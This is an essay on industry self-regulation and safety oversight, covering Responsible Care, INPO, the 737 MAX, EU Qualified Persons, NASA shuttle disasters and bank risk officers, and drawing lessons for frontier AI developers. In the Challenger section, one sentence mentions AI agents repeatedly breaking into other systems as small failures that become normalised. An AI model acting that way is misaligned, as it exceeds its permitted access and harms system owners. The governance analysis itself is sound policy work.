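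### A chemical safety code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 per cent of the American public had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that an entire industry often suffers when its members fail to regulate themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

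The code contained more than 100 management practices, in areas such as emergency planning and waste, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any when researchers studied the programme a decade later.

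Safety frameworks at frontier developers work in much the same way, so the chemical code is a useful test of what voluntary promises achieve. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, is the best-known study of the code.

A study of Responsible Care covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants. The remaining plants served as the comparison group.

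American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could use these reports instead of relying on what companies said about the code. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally release in a given year, based on its size and branch of the industry, and calculated how far each plant was above or below that amount.

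Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and they did not improve any faster. In some models they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but this method could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

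The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. Someone who looked only at the members could easily have credited the code with a decline that was happening anyway. AI developers' safety practices may also improve after they sign an accord, but without a comparison group nobody will know whether the accord was the reason.

King and Lenox suggest that the code made good and bad companies look alike. A heavy polluter could join, point to its membership after an accident and face less pressure to improve. They acknowledge a rival explanation, that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more accurately.

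In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After adjusting for companies' choice of whether to join the programme, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside it.

But the same two economists found that the programme reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that members had 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

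The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes work best when they ask companies to do what already protects them. A frontier developer has a similar interest in preventing the theft of its model weights, but much less interest in delaying a profitable model that might help a stranger make a weapon.

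Outside auditors did not solve the problem either. The programme made independent certification compulsory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants studied between 1996 and 2010. The certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, but a company with an excellent system can still pollute heavily. The White House accord's audits have the same weakness because they cover controls rather than models.

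In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that successful programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care introduced impartial checks, but these alone do not seem to have reduced emissions.

Researchers would find it hard to learn even this much about AI. Chemists can measure a chlorine release, plants' processes stay similar for years, and the law requires companies to report the results for each factory. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is. Because California's incident reports are anonymised, researchers will not be able to use them to compare companies that keep their promises with those that do not.

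### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The American nuclear industry built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should set and police higher standards of its own. Plant operators responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

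INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers on loan from other operators to inspect each plant. At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, each site had a five- to six-week inspection every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and follows up on the problems it finds. Its budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, is roughly 11 times that of the federal centre that tests AI models.

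INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. If a company ignores its findings, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the company's membership.

Operators have strong reasons to listen, however. INPO's reports go to a collective insurer that the operators sponsor, and the insurer looks for problems that could affect whether it should insure a plant. The operators also share the cost of one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the plant's own $500 million of liability insurance, every operator in the country may have to contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. The owner of four reactors could therefore owe more than $600 million for an accident at another operator's plant. These figures come from the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear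 Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's federal regulator.

The most important difference from Responsible Care is the NRC, which licenses plants, stations inspectors at them and can order them to shut down. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that an operator has failed to report.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why peer pressure needed a regulator behind it. In January 1986, INPO's president warned the chairman of the company that ran the plant in a letter that its standards were "unacceptably low", according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running for another 14 months. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been inattentive in the control room and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem, according to the NRC's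 *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

INPO then wrote another report calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president resigned in February 1988 after the report became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). INPO had identified the trouble first, but the reactors stopped only when the government ordered it.

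INPO normally keeps its reports confidential. It argues that operators would become defensive and share less if the public could read them. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the NRC did not use INPO's inspections in place of its own. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC left the public without a warning by deciding not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

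A good self-regulator can also lead the government to do less. GAO found that in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In 2017 the industry proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). AI developers could make a similar request once they have embedded evaluators and board committees in place.

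Nuclear plant safety has improved greatly since 1979, and INPO probably deserves some of the credit. It is hard to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox cite research describing INPO as highly successful, but they attribute that success partly to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them and the regulator's power to punish.

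AI has only about five frontier developers, so the number of companies is an even smaller obstacle there, but competition is a much larger one. Most electricity companies had local monopolies when INPO began, so a company could let another's engineers study its plant without giving away a commercial advantage. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things worth billions of dollars. Oil & Gas Journal raised similar concerns about copying INPO in offshore drilling, where companies also have secrets to protect and could face antitrust claims if they acted together.

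INPO's method of learning from frequent small failures would transfer better to AI. INPO collects reports of minor events, analyses them and sends lessons to every plant, and members must act on the most serious ones. Frontier developers had many such events in 2026, and Meta or Google might have learned through a shared reporting system about failures that OpenAI had already seen. But a lesson about one model's behaviour may not apply to the next, whereas a lesson about a faulty valve stays useful for decades because reactor designs change slowly.

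Shared liability could carry over too, if Congress required it. If each developer had to pay $5 billion towards the damage from a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would want to know whether its rivals' safeguards worked and would have a reason to support inspections. Nuclear operators share liability because federal law makes them contribute, not through voluntary agreement.

### Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

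Aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking of a new design before anyone flies in it, although Dario Amodei and others who call for AI rules like those for aircraft usually have in mind checks by government experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows companies such as Boeing to appoint employees who judge, on the agency's behalf, whether a design meets its requirements. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to the company.

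The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives published an investigation that cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing staff who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had legal authority from the government, but Boeing still set their pay and decided their promotions.

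The investigators also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials did not realise how much it had changed.

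Pressure affected the regulator as well. FAA specialists objected that debris from a failing engine could cut the aircraft's rudder cables, but their managers sided with Boeing. An outside regulator can therefore have the same problem as a company if the staff who understand a danger can only advise the people who decide.

In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for company managers to interfere with employees doing certification work, and required the FAA to approve anyone newly appointed to that work. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing's reforms in 2024 found less opportunity for interference than before. But it warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn.

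Aviation has most of the advantages AI lacks. Engineers test aircraft against detailed standards, a design stays in use for decades, and airlines report large numbers of minor incidents. The system still failed when the employees applying the standards depended on the company seeking approval. Testers at an AI developer would face similar pressure, with far fewer agreed standards to support a refusal.

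The FAA could also ground the 737 MAX, and no American official has a comparable power over AI. It did so only after China, the European Union and several other authorities had acted. The plane did not carry American passengers again for about 20 months.

### The person who certifies every batch of medicine

The closest existing equivalent to a safety officer with a veto is the Qualified Person in European drug manufacturing, a role that dates from 1975. EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires every company licensed to make medicines to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. Nobody may sell a batch until a Qualified Person has certified in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's authorisation.

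Under the directive, a Qualified Person normally needs a university-level qualification in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related science, and practical experience in a licensed factory. The company must provide the facilities the Qualified Person needs, and the register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

Qualified Persons are personally responsible for their duties. Member states must enforce those duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. Further penalties depend on national law and can include criminal prosecution. A Qualified Person who gives in to the head of sales over a batch therefore risks their career, and perhaps a conviction, for a small gain to the company.

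Suppose a factory has made 200,000 vials of an injected drug and the head of production wants to ship them. The Qualified Person refuses to certify the batch because the records do not show that one filling machine was sterile. The company can look for the missing evidence or destroy the vials. If it ships them without certification, it breaks the law and risks its manufacturing licence.

Management might ask a second Qualified Person at the company to approve the batch, but that person would take on the same personal responsibility. The company could also dismiss the first Qualified Person, since the directive does not protect against dismissal. But it would have to tell the regulator immediately that it had replaced one unexpectedly, and an inspector might well ask why.

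The Qualified Person rule works like the two-key approval in Anthropic's 2025 policy, except that a board cannot cancel it. The company can still withhold a batch that the Qualified Person has certified.

Lawmakers could copy several parts of the arrangement directly, since these don't depend on how well anyone can test a model. A law could forbid a company to release a frontier model without a named officer's signature, require it to give that officer the necessary staff and evidence, and make it notify a regulator when it replaces the officer.

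The Qualified Person's judgement is harder to copy. Regulators have already decided that the medicine is safe and effective enough to sell and approved a specification for it. The Qualified Person checks whether each new batch meets that specification. An AI safety officer has to decide whether a new product is safe without an agreed specification, which is closer to the medicines regulator's job than to the Qualified Person's.

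A refusal would also disrupt an AI developer more than a drug manufacturer. A Qualified Person may certify hundreds of batches in a year, and each refusal usually loses the company a single batch. An AI safety officer would make only a few decisions a year, and one refusal could delay the company's main product. The AI officer would therefore face more pressure and have fewer decisions to learn from.

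AI also lacks professional licensing. Drug companies can draw on people with recognised qualifications and a shared idea of good practice, so a Qualified Person who refuses to certify a batch can point to what any colleague would have done. AI safety has no required degree or disciplinary body, and its experts disagree about basic questions. If safety officers were personally liable without clear standards, the job might mainly attract people who would refuse everything or who do not understand the risk they are taking.

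A licensed individual may not be essential. American drug rules give a company's quality control unit the power to approve or reject a batch without requiring a named person to certify it, and American medicines are not obviously less safe. But both systems have government inspectors and a legal ban on selling medicines that fail their specifications, so a title alone would probably achieve much less.

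### The objections before Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-ring seals had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch the night before.

In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting to launch until the temperature reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was inconclusive because an earlier flight in warm weather had also shown damage. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately.

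During the break, a senior manager at Thiokol told the vice-president of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, who still objected, and the company told NASA it supported the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

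The engineers could only advise on the decision, and other people could reverse it in half an hour. They also had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although a contractor normally had to show that it was safe. The NASA officials who gave final approval did not know about the dispute. A rule requiring written objections to reach the final decision-maker would have corrected this last failure with almost no effort.

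The commission recommended an independent safety office reporting to the head of NASA, and the agency set one up that year. But the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work at NASA's centres, and safety staff still depended on the managers they were supposed to check.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. On 1 February, *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The investigators found that engineers had again been expected to prove that a danger existed, this time without the pictures that might have proved it.

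Both accidents followed many smaller warnings. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, and most earlier flights had lost foam. Each safe return made the next warning seem less serious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Frequent small failures are therefore useful as warnings only if someone outside the project decides what counts as a failure. Frontier developers could make the same mistake if agents keep breaking into other systems and nobody is seriously harmed.

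### How NASA's technical authorities work now

The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board recommended in August 2003 that NASA create an independent technical authority. The authority would set technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an abnormal event and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

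NASA introduced a version of this in 2005 and soon reorganised it. Today the agency has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Their staff work alongside each project but report through a separate chain of command, and their funding does not depend on the project manager.

When a serious risk remains, the project manager must formally accept it, the relevant technical authorities must agree to the decision, and the safety organisation must find the risk acceptable. If the risk is to human life, the people who will take it (the astronauts, on a crewed flight) or their representative must also consent.

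If a technical authority and a project manager at NASA disagree, the dispute moves up both chains of command, one level at a time, until someone resolves it or it reaches the agency's administrator. The project can sometimes continue in the meantime, but its manager must tell the next level of the technical authority. A technical authority can do more than advise but has no final veto, because the administrator can overrule it.

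In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer went on record against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, and the flight was safe. He had reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. The two officials kept their objections on the record but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew had a refuge.

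The dispute went much better than the one before *Challenger*. The person who made the decision heard the objections directly, gave a reason and took responsibility in public. The dispute also shows that an independent authority may still be overruled on an important launch.

NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after *Columbia* and did not lose another crew. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the new system. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more flights safely. NASA also made technical changes, such as inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

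A frontier developer is more like NASA than like a drug company. Both make a small number of very expensive launches, each somewhat different from the last, and their own staff know more about them than anyone outside. No outside regulator licenses NASA's flights, and its technical authorities exist under internal rules that the agency can rewrite. A developer could therefore copy these authorities' separate funding, separate chain of command and recorded appeals without waiting for a law.

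The rule about consent does not apply to AI. Astronauts know the danger and can refuse to fly, but if an AI model helps someone cause an epidemic, the victims will not have had that choice. Griffin could also rely on the space station as a refuge, and a company that publishes its model's weights has no equivalent.

### Bank risk officers in the 2008 crisis

Spaceflight accidents are too rare to study statistically, but there are many banks, and they often lose money. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) used the 2008 financial crisis to test whether banks with more powerful risk officers did better. They studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

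The researchers could not observe independence directly, so they used company filings to build an index that gave each bank one score per year. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and earned a large amount relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

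Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Banks that had scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

The risk officers may not have caused the difference. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and the bank would then have done well even if the officer had achieved nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time. This removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture but not the effect of a change in culture, such as when a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets in the same year.

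The index also measures status more than power. Few of these officers could veto a trade the chief executive wanted. A highly paid officer may have been more influential, or the bank may have paid more to someone it already listened to. The study supports giving a safety officer seniority and access to the board, but it can't show what a veto would add.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Here too, the reporting line may not have caused the difference, but the finding fits what happened at Boeing and NASA, where staff were weakest when they depended on the managers they had to challenge.

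After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve required large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Despite this rule, Silicon Valley Bank went without a permanent chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. It failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds.

Like AI and unlike medicine, banking has products that change quickly. Before 2008, banks measured the risk of new mortgage securities with models based on years when house prices had mostly risen, and the models badly underestimated the losses. AI safety tests could fail in the same way if a new model behaves differently from the ones researchers used to design the tests.

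Banks nonetheless have two advantages over AI developers. They see gains and losses every day, so a risk officer can often show that a warning was correct before any disaster happens. Supervisors can inspect a bank's books and restrict its business. There are also too few frontier developers for anyone to repeat Ellul and Yerramilli's study on AI companies and get a reliable answer.

### The cases compared

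| Who could object or stop | Authority | Legal backing | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical trade association, under Responsible Care | Could expel members, but had expelled none by the time of the main study | None | None in particular | Members' emissions fell no faster than other firms'; accidents probably fell |
| INPO | Inspects and scores plants, presses boards, can suspend membership | None of its own, but the NRC can close a plant | All operators fund it, and it employs its own inspectors | Probably helped to improve safety; could not correct Peach Bottom alone |
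| Boeing's certification engineers, before the 2020 reforms | Judged compliance on the FAA's behalf | Delegated federal authority | Weak, since Boeing controlled pay and promotion | The 737 MAX entered service with a fatal flaw; 346 people died |
| Qualified Person | Must certify each batch before sale | EU directive and national law | The regulator learns of an unexpected replacement; no bar on dismissal | In use since 1975; effect on safety hard to isolate |
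| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Advisory | None | None | Managers overruled them; seven people died |
| NASA's technical authorities | Must agree to serious risks; the administrator can overrule them | NASA's internal rules | Separate funding and chain of command | No crew lost in 22 later shuttle flights, which is weak evidence |
| Bank chief risk officers | Mostly advisory, with access to the board | Federal rules for large banks since the crisis | Report to the board's risk committee as well as the chief executive | Banks with stronger risk officers lost less in 2008; the cause is uncertain |
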